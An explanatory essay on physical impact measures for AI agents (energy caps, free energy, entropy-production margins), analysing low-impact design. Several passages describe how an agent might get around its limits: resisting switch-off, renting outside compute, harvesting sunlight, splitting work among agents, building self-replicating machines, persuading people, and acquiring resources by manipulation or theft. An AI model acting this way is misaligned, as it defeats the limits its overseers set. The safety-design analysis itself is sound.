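# Energy use, entropy production and matter moved as measures of an AI's impact

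## Why measure an AI's impact in physical units

An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and an impact measure is a number for how much one of those actions changes the world. AI safety researchers look for such measures because they let a designer penalise or forbid large changes without first listing everything that could go wrong. Most candidates are abstract. For example, one well-known family compares how many states of the world the agent can still reach after acting.

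A designer could measure an AI agent's impact by the energy it uses, the entropy it produces, or the matter it moves. Each would be a physical proxy for the harm that the designer wants to limit. Entropy, in joules per kelvin, is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and so lost its capacity to do work.

### Side effects and the low-impact agent

The usual illustration of the problem is the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, rewrote the scene as a computer program. Mickey's score depends on whether the cauldron is full, and the broom takes whichever action it predicts will give a high expected score. The goal looks modest because the score doesn't rise with each pail of water.

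The trouble is that the program maximises its expected score. Suppose it puts the chance that the cauldron is full at 99.9%. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so another pail raises the chance a little. Mickey left his dry floor out of the score, so the broom keeps adding water. Switching the program off may not work either, because that would lower the expected score, and a program that predicts its surroundings well enough will favour actions that prevent it.

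The flood is a side effect. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact the agent's objective did not require. Her example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. It could walk around the vase, but the direct path goes through it. She thinks many of the catastrophes people imagine are side effects too. In the best-known one, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth into paperclips along the way.

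One response is to build a low-impact agent, which finishes its task while changing as little else as possible. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, gives the example of painting all cars pink. A low-impact agent would not do this with nanomachines that kept replicating after the last car was painted, because their effect would be far larger than the task requires. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this work, divides the design problem into choosing a default world for comparison, measuring the difference from it, and modeling what each action will do.

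### Penalties, caps and the null action

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general form as

$$U = u - \mu R$$

The agent maximises $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its score on the task, $R$ is its impact, and $\mu$ is the weight given to impact relative to the task. If $R$ is in joules, $\mu$ is the amount of task score the designer would give up to save one joule. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on $u$ but none on $R$, so a large enough impact outweighs any success at the task.

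As a made-up example of the formula, suppose the broom's task score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and its impact is the number of pails it fetches. Nine pails leave the score at zero, ten raise it to 0.999, an eleventh would add 0.0005, and later ones would add less. With $\mu = 0.001$, ten pails give 0.999 − 0.010 = 0.989. An eleventh would add 0.001 to the penalty but only 0.0005 to the score, so the broom stops at ten. With $\mu = 0.0001$, the eleventh pail is worth fetching. With $\mu = 0.2$, the penalty for ten pails is 2, about twice the highest possible score, so the broom fetches none.

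Here, a wide range of weights, from 0.0005 to just under 0.1, produces the right behaviour. In a real case, nobody knows which weights would work. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a weight $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing and then gradually lowering it, but they did not think this especially safe. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip useful behaviour and lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There might also be no weight that works, because news that the AI had done anything at all could spread and influence economic policy or the future of AI research.

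The designer can also write the idea as a cap, where the AI maximises $u$ subject to $R \le B$ and $B$ is the largest impact the designer will tolerate. If $R$ is a physical quantity, $B$ is a limit in the same units, and the designer no longer has to decide how much task score a joule is worth. The drawback is that the AI has no incentive to reduce its impact below the cap. If filling a cauldron takes ten pails of water, a broom limited to nine fails, and a broom limited to fifteen can carry all fifteen without penalty.

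Either form needs a baseline against which to measure impact. The usual baseline is the null action, in which the agent does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes inaction as the common baseline in research on side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world as it is with the world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that second world some probability, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

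The choice is harder than it looks, and Naiff and Goel go through the options:

- If the reference is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent gains by freezing everything in place. In a test that Krakovna described, it would push sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person could not eat it.
- If the reference is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent gains by undoing whatever it has already done, whether or not the undoing hurts anyone.
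- If the reference is the world in which the agent stops acting from now on, a self-driving car entering a bend has a crash as its standard of comparison.

Krakovna added that "doing nothing" usually has a clear meaning in toy environments, where the program contains an explicit idle move, but has no clear meaning in the real world.

### Why joules and kilograms

Arbital argues that a designer who lists bad effects for the agent to avoid, instead of measuring its impact in physical units, would need to know a great deal about what people want, because "bad" and "important" are value-laden. A list also covers only what its writer thought of, so it would omit anything new that the agent later gains the ability to affect.

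Impact measures might make it possible to limit an AI's harm without specifying everything people care about. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky hoped that a much simpler quantity, roughly "impact on everything", might set an upper limit on the complicated quantity "impact on everything people care about", so that keeping the first small would keep the second small too. His intuition was that aliens with quite different minds could work on the same problem and arrive at a measure that humans would also accept as safe.

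Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure with no human values in it probably cannot be useful in the way people want, a point she credited to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. In an example from Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters depends on whether the water was special to somebody, which cannot be determined from a description of the splash. Krakovna was lukewarm about the example, and she thought an impact measure could include some human preferences without losing its advantages.

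Physical proxies are about as value-free as a measure can be, because the definition of a joule makes no reference to people. Unlike the abstract measures, energy and mass also have standard units that ordinary instruments can read. An electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours, each of which is 3.6 million joules, and a scale weighs what goes through a gate. Energy and mass also obey conservation laws. Whatever enters a region must either leave it or stay there, so an inspector who meters everything that crosses the boundary can calculate the net change inside without understanding what happens there.

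Household instruments don't measure entropy, and engineers calculate it from heat and temperature. A 1,000-watt heater in a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin) produces entropy at about 1,000 ÷ 293 = 3.4 watts per kelvin. Entropy also isn't conserved. Irreversible processes create it and nothing destroys it, so the balance at a system's boundary gives the amount created inside. Mass is conserved, but "matter moved" is not, because a machine can move the same kilogram twice.

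Abstract impact measures usually rely on the agent's own model of the world, and Naiff and Goel point out that the agent could improve its score by altering that model without reducing its real impact. A physical meter that someone else controls is harder to fool, though a capable agent might interfere with that too.

The simplest energy rule would be a fixed cap on the joules an agent may use. In the forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, Fowler would require the rate of entropy production near the agent to stay within a fixed margin of what it would have been if the agent had not acted. Arbital considers adding up how far all atoms move from where they would be under the null action, then lists the faults of this measure.

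### What a measure has to pass

Yudkowsky set two conditions for a safe impact measure, and both apply to physical proxies. The measure must flag harmful actions, so that nothing that destroys a great deal of value counts as low impact. It must also let useful actions through, because a measure that flags nearly everything cannot separate a dangerous plan from an ordinary one.

An impact measure has to flag harmful actions without blocking useful work, and either condition is easy to meet alone. A rule that forbids every action flags all the harmful ones, and a measure that always returns zero never blocks useful work. Energy fails the first condition if an agent can do something terrible with very few joules, and the second if ordinary good work sometimes takes a lot of them, as running an aluminium smelter does. The first condition is harder to meet for a more capable agent, because an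 agent under a penalty gains by finding harmful plans that the measure misses, and a capable agent is better at finding them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the measure to hold up even for an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe.

Existing systems already show some tension between the conditions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports tests in which language-model agents could do one another favours that sometimes damaged an absent team's work. A penalty on favours that harmed the absent team cut the harm rate among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. That is a fairly good trade, but the experimenters could identify the harm and penalise it directly. A designer who penalises energy use has to hope that it is correlated with harm.

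### The match and the house

Choosing a physical unit, such as joules, still leaves two different things to count. One is the energy, entropy or matter that passes through the agent and its equipment. The other is the physical changes elsewhere that would not have happened without the agent's action, whoever supplies the energy.

A trigger is a small action that releases a much larger store of energy. A wooden match, for example, releases about a kilojoule as it burns. If it sets fire to a house containing five tonnes of timber and furniture, and each kilogram gives off around 16 million joules, the fire releases about 80 billion joules, roughly 80 million times as much as the match. Almost all of that energy was already stored in the timber and furniture.

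A limit on the energy an AI itself uses does badly on both tests. A match releases the same one kilojoule whether it lights a stove or starts an arson fire, so the limit does not distinguish the two. A limit strict enough to forbid the match would also forbid running a 10-watt lamp for two minutes.

Counting the energy released by an action's effects includes the fire started by a match, but it loses much of the advantage of measuring in joules. A meter can measure the energy the agent itself uses, but the effect of striking the match is the difference between the fire and what would have happened if nobody had struck the match. Because that alternative never happened, someone has to predict it, which again requires a null action and a world model.

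Measuring an agent's impact in physical units requires an accounting boundary, which specifies the space and time within which flows of energy and matter are attributed to the agent. Suppose an agent burns down a house with a match. If the boundary contains only the hand and the match, the total is a kilojoule. If it contains the whole street for one night, the total is 80 billion joules. If it extends over several centuries, the total falls back towards zero, because the timber would have rotted or burned anyway and released about as much heat. The one-night total for the street would be the same whether the fire burned an occupied house or five tonnes of scrap wood that its owner wanted to burn.

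Designers who have had to decide what counts as an AI's impact have tended to leave out its own energy use. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure tracks a vast number of variables about the world, but they exclude the AI's own electricity consumption because it is too directly connected with whether the AI is on. They would accept the consumption of the whole county, provided the AI's share disappears in the noise. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a way to price an agent's actions as an insurer might. A contract names the outside things that count, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, and the action that counts as doing nothing. Sending an email counts, but the agent's internal reasoning and the text it generates along the way do not, although a language model uses its electricity to produce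 them.

An AI's own energy use can be a misleading measure of its impact, because an agent can sometimes save energy by doing more harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals. An agent under a tight fuel budget would therefore have a reason to kill them.

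## Limiting the energy an agent may use

A cap on energy needs careful wording, because an agent can't use energy up. A kettle that boils a litre of water turns about 335,000 joules of electricity into heat. Two hours later the water has cooled, the kitchen is slightly warmer, and all 335,000 joules still exist. The kettle has used up that energy's capacity to do work, such as lifting a weight or turning a motor. Physicists call this capacity free energy.

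### Free energy and power

For a system at a fixed temperature, the definition is

$$F = U - TS$$

where $U$ is the energy in the system, $T$ is its temperature in kelvin and $S$ is its entropy. The most work anyone can get out of the system at that temperature is the amount by which $F$ falls.

Because the water in the kettle is hotter than the room, engineers can calculate how much work a perfect engine could extract while the water cooled to room temperature. For a litre at 100 °C in a room at 20 °C, this is about 39,000 joules, compared with the 335,000 joules of work the electricity could have done. Water that has cooled to room temperature can do no work.

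An energy limit therefore has to apply to free energy, the energy that can do work. For electricity and fuel, an ordinary meter reading is close enough, because nearly all of their energy is free energy. The difference matters for heat. A warm bath contains several million joules, but little of that energy can do work.

The designer could instead limit power, the rate of energy use in watts (joules per second). Limiting power does not by itself limit total energy, and limiting total energy does not limit power. An agent allowed to draw one kilowatt for a century could use 3.2 trillion joules, about three quarters of the energy in a kiloton of TNT. An agent with a budget of one million joules and no limit on power could release it all in a thousandth of a second, at a gigawatt.

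### A budget of space, time and energy

*Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) proposes a physical budget for AI agents. The paper examines goals that someone might give a very capable autonomous AI, and finds that several harmless-sounding ones go wrong when the AI pursues them single-mindedly. An AI that maximises energy production might turn the Earth into a nuclear furnace, and one that maximises wisdom might torture people to measure how much pain they can stand.

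His simplest remedy was to add constraints to the problem the AI is solving. The agent would get a limited budget of space, time and energy, and would wait for a new command when the budget ran out. He reasoned that such agents would "never go out of their way to make big changes" to the environment. He thought it very improbable, though, that a misprogrammed AI would destroy the world.

Özkural did not say how large the budget should be, and the size matters a lot. In *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky considers an agent for which every plan has a slightly better alternative that costs one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). If the agent maximises its expected score, it will use up all the energy in the universe. A budget would make it stop at the limit, but it would still have a reason to use the whole budget, so its jobs would normally end with it out of energy and waiting for orders.

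The enchanted broom needs a small, precisely set energy budget. Lifting a 10-kilogram pail of water by one metre takes 98 joules, so lifting the ten pails that fill the cauldron takes 980, ignoring the energy the broom uses to walk. A budget of 1,000 joules would stop the broom once the cauldron is full. With 10,000 joules, about what ten matches release, it could lift 102 pails, and roughly 900 litres would overflow.

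Özkural also saw that an energy budget doesn't contain the consequences of what an agent does within it. He thought the agent would also need a non-interference clause, such as one forbidding physical damage to other agents or any action that shortens their lives. He considered this harder to specify. The agent would have to recognise living things and know what damages them, which is some of the knowledge that a limit in joules was meant to make unnecessary.

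### Other limits on resources and effort

Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games would break into computers to get more processing power. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he wanted designers to prove mathematically that an early system would use only the resources they had specified, so that it could not acquire more. His slides for Self-Aware Systems, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), had already listed the idea among desired safety properties.

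Unlike Özkural's budget, Omohundro's limit applies to particular resources that the designer names, is enforced by a proof, and is temporary, because each restricted system would help to design a more powerful and less restricted successor. Omohundro warned that a proof is reliable only if its model of the machine is accurate. A system with a motive to exceed its limit would look for physical situations that the model describes wrongly, so he wanted the system's own goals to favour obeying the limit too.

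Omohundro gave a reason to expect that limits on free energy would matter in the worst cases. In an open conflict, a system with too little matter or free energy can neither defend itself nor attack successfully. This is also a reason not to give safe systems tight budgets while other people build unrestricted ones. Omohundro thought safe systems would need more resources than harmful ones to keep up with them.

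Some proposals limit resources to limit intelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes restricting an AI's memory, clock speed or electricity to keep its abilities near the human level. A limit on electricity constrains ability only loosely, because improved hardware can do more computation with the same power. The paper cites an upper estimate of $10^{17}$ operations per second for the human brain. Omohundro describes a computer design by the engineer Eric Drexler, which nobody has built, that would perform a hundred times as many, $10^{19}$ operations per second, on one kilowatt.

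Another approach is to put the limit into the goal. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. These limits are nearly the same as Özkural's, but nobody has to meter anything. A broom that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron has no reason to keep fetching water once it has found one. It also has no reason to avoid a plan that floods the room, because that plan also meets the standard. A budget would at least limit the size of the flood, so the two ideas fit together fairly well.

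Taylor et al. (2016) want an AI to use only enough resources to do its job pretty well. They point out that many systems already behave this way because they lack the resources to do anything else, but that this limit becomes less reliable as systems improve. An energy budget would deliberately keep their resources limited.

Limiting an agent's energy use would lower its performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limiting how hard an AI optimises, on the theory that an AI needs more optimisation to find a way of cheating than to find the intended behaviour. The paper says the benefit is unlikely to justify the lost performance, because the limit restricts all planning and execution, as an energy cap also would.

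A designer could also penalize energy use without forbidding it. The forum post *Laziness in AI* suggests a heavy penalty for hard work, and one commenter there proposes having the AI predict how many joules each candidate goal would take. An AI whose goal is to see smiling faces, for example, could say kind things to people or wire up their facial muscles. The penalty would discourage the wiring because it takes far more energy. But the shortest path for Krakovna's robot goes through the vase, so a penalty on joules gives it one more reason to break the vase.

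### Enforcing a budget

Keeping a program inside a budget is fairly easy. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) uses a running balance:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - L(y_t, \eta_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the budget remaining at step $t$, and $L$ is the amount that action $\eta_t$ uses in situation $y_t$. Before each step, the program removes from the agent's options every action that would use more than $b_t$, so the agent can't exceed the budget.

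The paper keeps this rule separate from safety constraints, such as avoiding a collision or preventing dangerously low blood sugar. The program can check the energy budget from the current situation and the action alone, but whether there will be a collision also depends on later events, which are partly due to chance. For a physical robot, even energy use is uncertain in advance, so its designer would need a safety margin or a circuit breaker.

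Builders of language-model agents already set budgets, usually in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) has the agent maximise its reward $J$ while its token cost $C$ stays at or below a budget $B$. The standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise

$$J - \lambda\,(C - B)$$

where $\lambda$ is a price per token. It plays the same part as the weight $\mu$ in Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty formula, but here the budget determines it. If the best plan leaves some of the budget unspent, $\lambda$ is zero and extra tokens are free. In practice the framework's controller raises the price as spending approaches $B$, which pushes the agent towards shorter reasoning and quicker action. The purpose is to control cost and delay, so the framework has no need to ask whether tokens track harm.

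Özkural's agent stops when its energy budget is nearly used up. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) favors an agent that degrades gracefully, by simplifying its approach, lowering its quality, or negotiating for more resources. This is sensible for office software but worrying for a safety limit, because an agent that can negotiate over its budget has a reason to become good at negotiating.

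### Actions ordered by energy

How much a cap in joules would rule out depends on how much energy AI uses. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. Other models may differ a great deal. *How much energy does AI really use* (Peters, 2025) reports an outside estimate, made without internal data, of up to 40 watt-hours per prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5. For data centres as a whole, United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible* gives an International Energy Agency projection of about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity use in 2030.

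The table adds some familiar actions, with the assumptions behind each figure. The figures include the energy an action consumes or releases, wherever that energy came from.

| Action | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a median Gemini text prompt | 864 J | 0.24 Wh, Google |
| Burning a match | about 1 kJ | heat from the wood |
| Firing a rifle | 3.2 kJ | 10 g bullet at 800 m/s |
| Answering a GPT-5 prompt, high estimate | 144 kJ | 40 Wh, Peters |
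| Boiling a litre of water | 335 kJ | from 20 °C, no losses |
| Making 1 kg of material in Drexler's proposed nanofactory | 4.7 MJ | 1.3 kW for an hour, Omohundro |
| Driving 100 km | about 220 MJ | 7 litres of petrol at 32 MJ each |
| Smelting a tonne of aluminium | about 50 GJ | 14,000 kWh of electricity |
| Exploding a 15-kiloton nuclear bomb | $6.3 \times 10^{13}$ J | $4.18 \times 10^{12}$ J per kiloton |
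| Running the world's data centres in 2030 | $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ J | 945 TWh, United Nations University |
| Taking the Earth apart | $2.2 \times 10^{32}$ J | work against gravity, $3GM^2/5R$ |

The last formula treats the Earth as a uniform sphere of mass $M$ and radius $R$, and $G$ is the gravitational constant. Taking the planet apart would take 66 trillion years, even with all the electricity supplied to the world's data centres in 2030. Any cap a designer might plausibly set would rule that out.

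An agent could kill everyone without taking the whole planet apart, so converting only the surface is a better test. The top metre of the world's land contains roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ kilograms of soil and rock. Turning that into something else with Drexler's nanofactory, at 4.7 million joules per kilogram, would take about $10^{24}$ joules, some 300,000 times what the data centres would use in a year. An energy cap would rule this out by a wide margin too.

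An energy cap also excludes mass manufacture on a smaller scale. With a cap of one billion joules, an agent could smelt 20 kilograms of aluminium or make about 210 kilograms of material in the nanofactory. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post by Alex Turner, likewise counts one paperclip as a small impact and a planet of paperclips as a large one, because an agent that has made a single paperclip can still do many other things with its remaining energy.

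An energy cap runs into trouble with the actions in the middle of the table. For the cap to separate harmful actions from useful ones, every harmful action would have to use more energy than any useful one. But writing a fraudulent email takes a single prompt, which uses 864 joules, while smelting a tonne of aluminium, which is useful, takes 50 billion, nearly 60 million times as much. A cap that lets an agent boil a litre of water also lets it fire a hundred rifle shots, and one high enough for smelting the aluminium lets it fire fifteen million.

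A designer can do better by setting a separate cap for each machine. A robot whose only job is to boil water could be allowed 400,000 joules at a time. That would move a car about 180 metres, while the energy needed to make a tonne of aluminium would move it more than 20,000 kilometres. The tighter cap helps, but the robot could still run over somebody nearby, or pour the boiling water over them without using extra energy.

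A fixed energy cap also allows an agent to do more as AI systems become more efficient. According to United Nations University, Google reports that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. A cap of one million joules would have allowed about 35 such prompts at the start of that year and about 1,150 at the end. Omohundro expects capable agents to try to use energy more efficiently, which would further increase what they could do under the cap.

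### Getting energy from elsewhere

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent uses only its own energy, but a cap gives it an obvious reason to find energy that isn't counted. Omohundro's list of ways a capable system might acquire resources includes trade, manipulation and theft, as well as better use of sources such as sunlight.

The simplest way around an energy limit is to buy computing from someone else. An agent that rents computers in another company's data centre uses that company's electricity, and the agent's own meter doesn't record it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognised this problem for their limits on hardware, and assumed that some other restriction would prevent the AI from buying computing power online.

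An agent can get energy from sunlight without buying it. One square metre of solar panel in a sunny place delivers about a kilowatt-hour a day, or 1.3 billion joules a year. If the designer's meter is on the cable from the wall, it won't record any of this energy.

The agent could also divide the work among other agents. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) summarises Drexler's argument that the main danger from AI comes from large collections of services rather than a single agent. The collection can be very capable even if each service has limited resources and a short-term goal. A thousand agents, each capped at one billion joules, could together use a trillion joules.

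An agent could also build machines that use energy outside its budget. Suppose a nanofactory weighed one kilogram and could copy itself in an hour using sunlight. The agent would spend 4.7 million joules on the first one, about as much as it takes to boil fourteen litres of water. After 24 hours of doubling, there would be nearly 17 million nanofactories, which together would have used about 79 trillion joules, more than the nuclear bomb in the table releases. They would need over 100 square kilometres of solar panels by then, so the supply of energy would still slow their growth, but the agent's budget wouldn't.

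The agent would also have no reason to give the machines it builds an energy budget like its own. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this point about quantilizers, agents that choose at random among, say, the best 1% of ordinary actions instead of always taking the very best. A quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds choose this way too. *Mild optimization* describes a similar problem with a system that wants to save effort. If it is clever enough, it may find that the easiest course is to build a second AI that works as hard as it can.

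### Drawing the boundary wider

A defender of energy caps can answer that the budget covered too little, and that it should include the energy used by everything the agent owns, rents, builds or instructs, and by everything those machines build in turn.

Counting every copy's energy use toward the original agent's total deals with the nanofactories, because the total passes one billion joules during the eighth hour, when there are fewer than 300 of them. The rule that the agent stops and waits must also apply to the copies, and someone must be able to find them all. Those are hard engineering problems, but the rule itself is clear. A shared total deals with the thousand cooperating agents in the same way, and a designer can request a data centre's meter readings.

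Energy limits are harder to apply to useful products, because these go on using energy after the agent has finished. Suppose an agent builds a house that takes 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year to heat, or 1.8 trillion joules over fifty years. If all of that counts, a cap of a billion joules would rule out building the house, and a penalty on energy would favour a house with no heating. Taylor et al. found the same fault in a more general impact measure, under which an AI could get a better score by building a house and then preventing the owner from moving in.

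The designer can't exempt all energy use that follows from the finished product, though this is the natural fix, since people wanted the product. In Arbital's pink car example, allowing every later consequence of a car's being pink also allows the replicating nanomachines. Similarly, the exemption that lets a family heat its house also allows the nanofactories. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to know which later uses people want, and that can't be learned from the amount of energy used.

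It is also unclear what counts as a machine the agent built. *Mild optimization* gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps one part of the world at a certain temperature long after the agent has left. Timers, scripts and automatic trading rules fall on a continuous range between the thermostat and a full second AI. Including all of them would count nearly everything the agent has ever set up against its limit, while including only full AIs would leave out the nanofactory, which needn't be intelligent.

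Energy used by people whom the agent influences is the hardest to count. If an agent persuades a contractor to demolish a building, the contractor's excavator burns the diesel. The agent doesn't own the excavator, didn't build it and never sent it an instruction. The designer could extend the boundary to cover anything a person does because of the agent, but then a meter is no longer enough. Someone also has to work out what the contractor would have done without the agent's persuasion.

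## Limiting the entropy an agent may produce

A designer could count the diesel in the contractor's excavator by comparing what happens in the whole neighbourhood with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Stephen Fowler's forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes a rule of this kind, using the entropy that the neighbourhood produces.

### Entropy and entropy production

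The nineteenth-century physicist Rudolf Clausius defined entropy through heat. When a system at temperature $T$ takes in a small amount of heat $dQ$, gently enough that the process could run backwards, its entropy rises by $dQ/T$. Adding up the steps gives the difference between two states:

$$S_2 - S_1 = \int_1^2 \frac{dQ}{T}$$

Irreversible processes also create entropy, and the amount they create is the entropy production. For a process at a fixed temperature, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, write it as

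$$\Sigma = \Delta S_{\text{sys}} + \frac{Q_{\text{diss}}}{T}$$

where $\Delta S_{\text{sys}}$ is the change in the system's own entropy and $Q_{\text{diss}}$ is the heat it gives off to its surroundings. Suppose a one-kilowatt heater runs for an hour in a room at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The heater itself is in the same state throughout, so $\Delta S_{\text{sys}}$ is zero. It gives off 3.6 million joules of heat, and 3,600,000 ÷ 300 = 12,000 joules per kelvin.

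The other term matters when the system itself changes. A litre of boiling water that cools to 20 °C loses about 1,010 joules per kelvin of entropy, while the room gains about 1,142. The difference, 132 joules per kelvin, is the entropy produced. Multiplying it by the room's temperature, 293 kelvin, gives the 39,000 joules of work that a perfect engine could have extracted. In general, entropy production times the temperature of the surroundings equals the free energy destroyed.

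A limit on entropy production is therefore close to a limit on free energy, but it leaves out whatever the agent stores. Takahashi and Hayashi split the energy a machine consumes into heat, changes in its internal energy, work it delivers elsewhere, and energy it stores for later. If an agent hoists a ten-tonne block ten metres with a 90% efficient motor, it draws 1,090 kilojoules, of which 981 are stored in the raised block and 109 become heat. All 1,090 would count toward an energy cap, but only the 109 that became heat would count toward an entropy limit. If the block fell, the stored energy would also become heat and count toward the entropy limit, but by then the block could have hurt someone.

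### The strawberry problem

The problem in Fowler's title comes from Yudkowsky. A designer has to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a fruit cell by cell is far beyond human engineering, so the AI must be extremely capable. If it makes the strawberries and then stops, the designer has managed both to direct it and to limit it.

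"Nothing else" can't be taken literally, because the AI has to get its atoms and equipment from somewhere. On a looser reading, the designer could fill a room, or a football stadium if necessary, with supplies and require the AI to leave the world outside alone.

Fowler quotes a version by Rob Bensinger, who argued in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that very hard tasks are dangerous whatever the AI's attitude towards people. He imagines choosing at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhuman feat of technology, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He expects that carrying out the chosen plan would almost certainly kill everyone, because it would involve knowledge and technology that can do many other dangerous things. The plan would also be more likely to succeed if it gathered as many resources as possible and removed anyone who might interfere.

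Fowler, like Arbital, distrusts lists of prohibitions, and thinks nobody could be confident that a finite list would constrain a superintelligence. An entropy limit replaces the list with a number. It mainly restricts resource gathering, since mining, building and manufacturing on a huge scale give off a lot of heat. Much of Bensinger's argument would still apply even under a perfect entropy limit, because dangerous knowledge does not give off much heat.

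### A margin around doing nothing

Fowler's rule compares two predictions for a region around the agent. Written out step by step, it works like this:

1. The designer marks out the region.
2. The agent predicts how much entropy the region would produce each second if the agent did not act at all.
3. For each plan it is considering, the agent predicts how much entropy the region would produce each second under that plan.
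4. It discards any plan whose prediction differs from the do-nothing prediction by more than a margin δ, and chooses among the rest by its ordinary goal.

In symbols, a plan is acceptable only if

$$\left|\dot\Sigma_{\text{plan}}(t) - \dot\Sigma_{\text{null}}(t)\right| \le \delta$$

at every time $t$, where $\dot\Sigma$ is the region's rate of entropy production in watts per kelvin.

This rule handles the match and the house much better than an energy budget does. A match that burns for twenty seconds gives off about 50 watts, or 0.17 watts per kelvin. If the house burns for four hours and releases 80 billion joules, the average is 5.6 million watts, or about 18,500 watts per kelvin. A margin set to allow the match still rules out the fire, because the rule counts heat from the timber as well as the match. It also counts heat from the contractor's diesel if the building stands inside the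 region.

Fowler claims that the rule would exclude almost every unexpected strategy that involves a high level of optimisation. He conjectures that an agent can do economically useful tasks while producing much less entropy than an existential disaster would require. If so, a designer could set δ between the two amounts.

A commenter objected that chaos, in which tiny differences grow until nobody can predict the details, is a problem for any measure based on a counterfactual. The commenter proposed that the agent instead learn the "causal backbone" of the world, roughly the main channels through which free energy flows and drives events. *The causal backbone conjecture* presents this as a way for an agent to avoid the information overload of modelling everything. Fowler doubted that "causal backbone" was the right description, because causality is hard to pin down in physics. He also thought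 chaos was only a small problem for his own rule, because the agent needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how much entropy the region would produce, not the exact counterfactual.

This reply has some merit, because entropy production is a total, and totals are often predictable even when the details aren't. For example, two forecasts for next month may put storms in different places but give nearly the same figure for the heat the Earth gives off.

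Whether an approximation is good enough depends on δ, though. A square kilometre of open ground can absorb several hundred million watts of sunlight at noon, and a passing cloud can remove most of it. If δ corresponds to a couple of thousand watts, the prediction has to be right to within about one part in a hundred thousand. If its plan doesn't affect the clouds, the agent can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming the same clouds in both predictions, so that the error cancels. A sealed room would be easier still to predict, and the strawberries could be grown in one.

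Fowler conceded that someone could construct environments where working out the counterfactual takes arbitrarily much computing and the agent behaves arbitrarily badly. He did not count this as a flaw, because people can do this for any proposal for safe AI.

The margin limits decreases in entropy production as well as increases, a problem that better prediction wouldn't remove. Suppose the house is already on fire when the agent arrives. Putting the fire out lowers the region's entropy production by about 18,500 watts per kelvin compared with doing nothing, which breaks the rule. The designer could limit only increases, which would allow the agent to fight fires but also to cut the power to a hospital.

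### Kettles, people and the Earth

A useful household robot should be able to boil a kettle. To allow for a two-kilowatt kettle in a room at 300 kelvin, the limit on entropy production needs a margin of 2,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 6.7 watts per kelvin.

Making two 20-gram strawberries in Drexler's nanofactory would take 188,000 joules. If the technology existed, an agent could make them in about a minute and a half without exceeding the kettle's margin.

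Inventing the nanofactory also produces entropy, because the AI's computers give off heat. If they draw a megawatt inside the region, they give off as much heat as 500 kettles. The designer must either put the computers outside the region or treat them as running in the do-nothing case too. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend that anyone measuring the extra energy an action uses define "doing nothing" and report the machine's idle consumption separately, and an entropy margin needs the same convention.

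A person produces little entropy compared with household appliances. Someone who eats about 2,100 kilocalories a day gives off about 100 watts of heat, which at about 300 kelvin produces entropy at 0.33 watts per kelvin. A margin that lets an agent run a two-kilowatt kettle is twenty times as large. If the agent locked a person in a room without water, the region's entropy production would hardly change until the person died, and would then fall by a twentieth of the margin. A margin narrow enough for the death to exceed it would also forbid turning on a 100-watt lamp, and an agent that was allowed the lamp could leave it on to cancel the change exactly.

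The rule also doesn't distinguish between breaking an object and leaving it intact. A one-kilogram vase that falls one metre from a table turns 9.8 joules into heat when it hits the floor. A robot that lowers the same vase gently turns about the same amount into heat in its brakes. Both produce 0.03 joules per kelvin of entropy, apart from a tiny difference due to the energy that goes into making new surfaces when the vase breaks.

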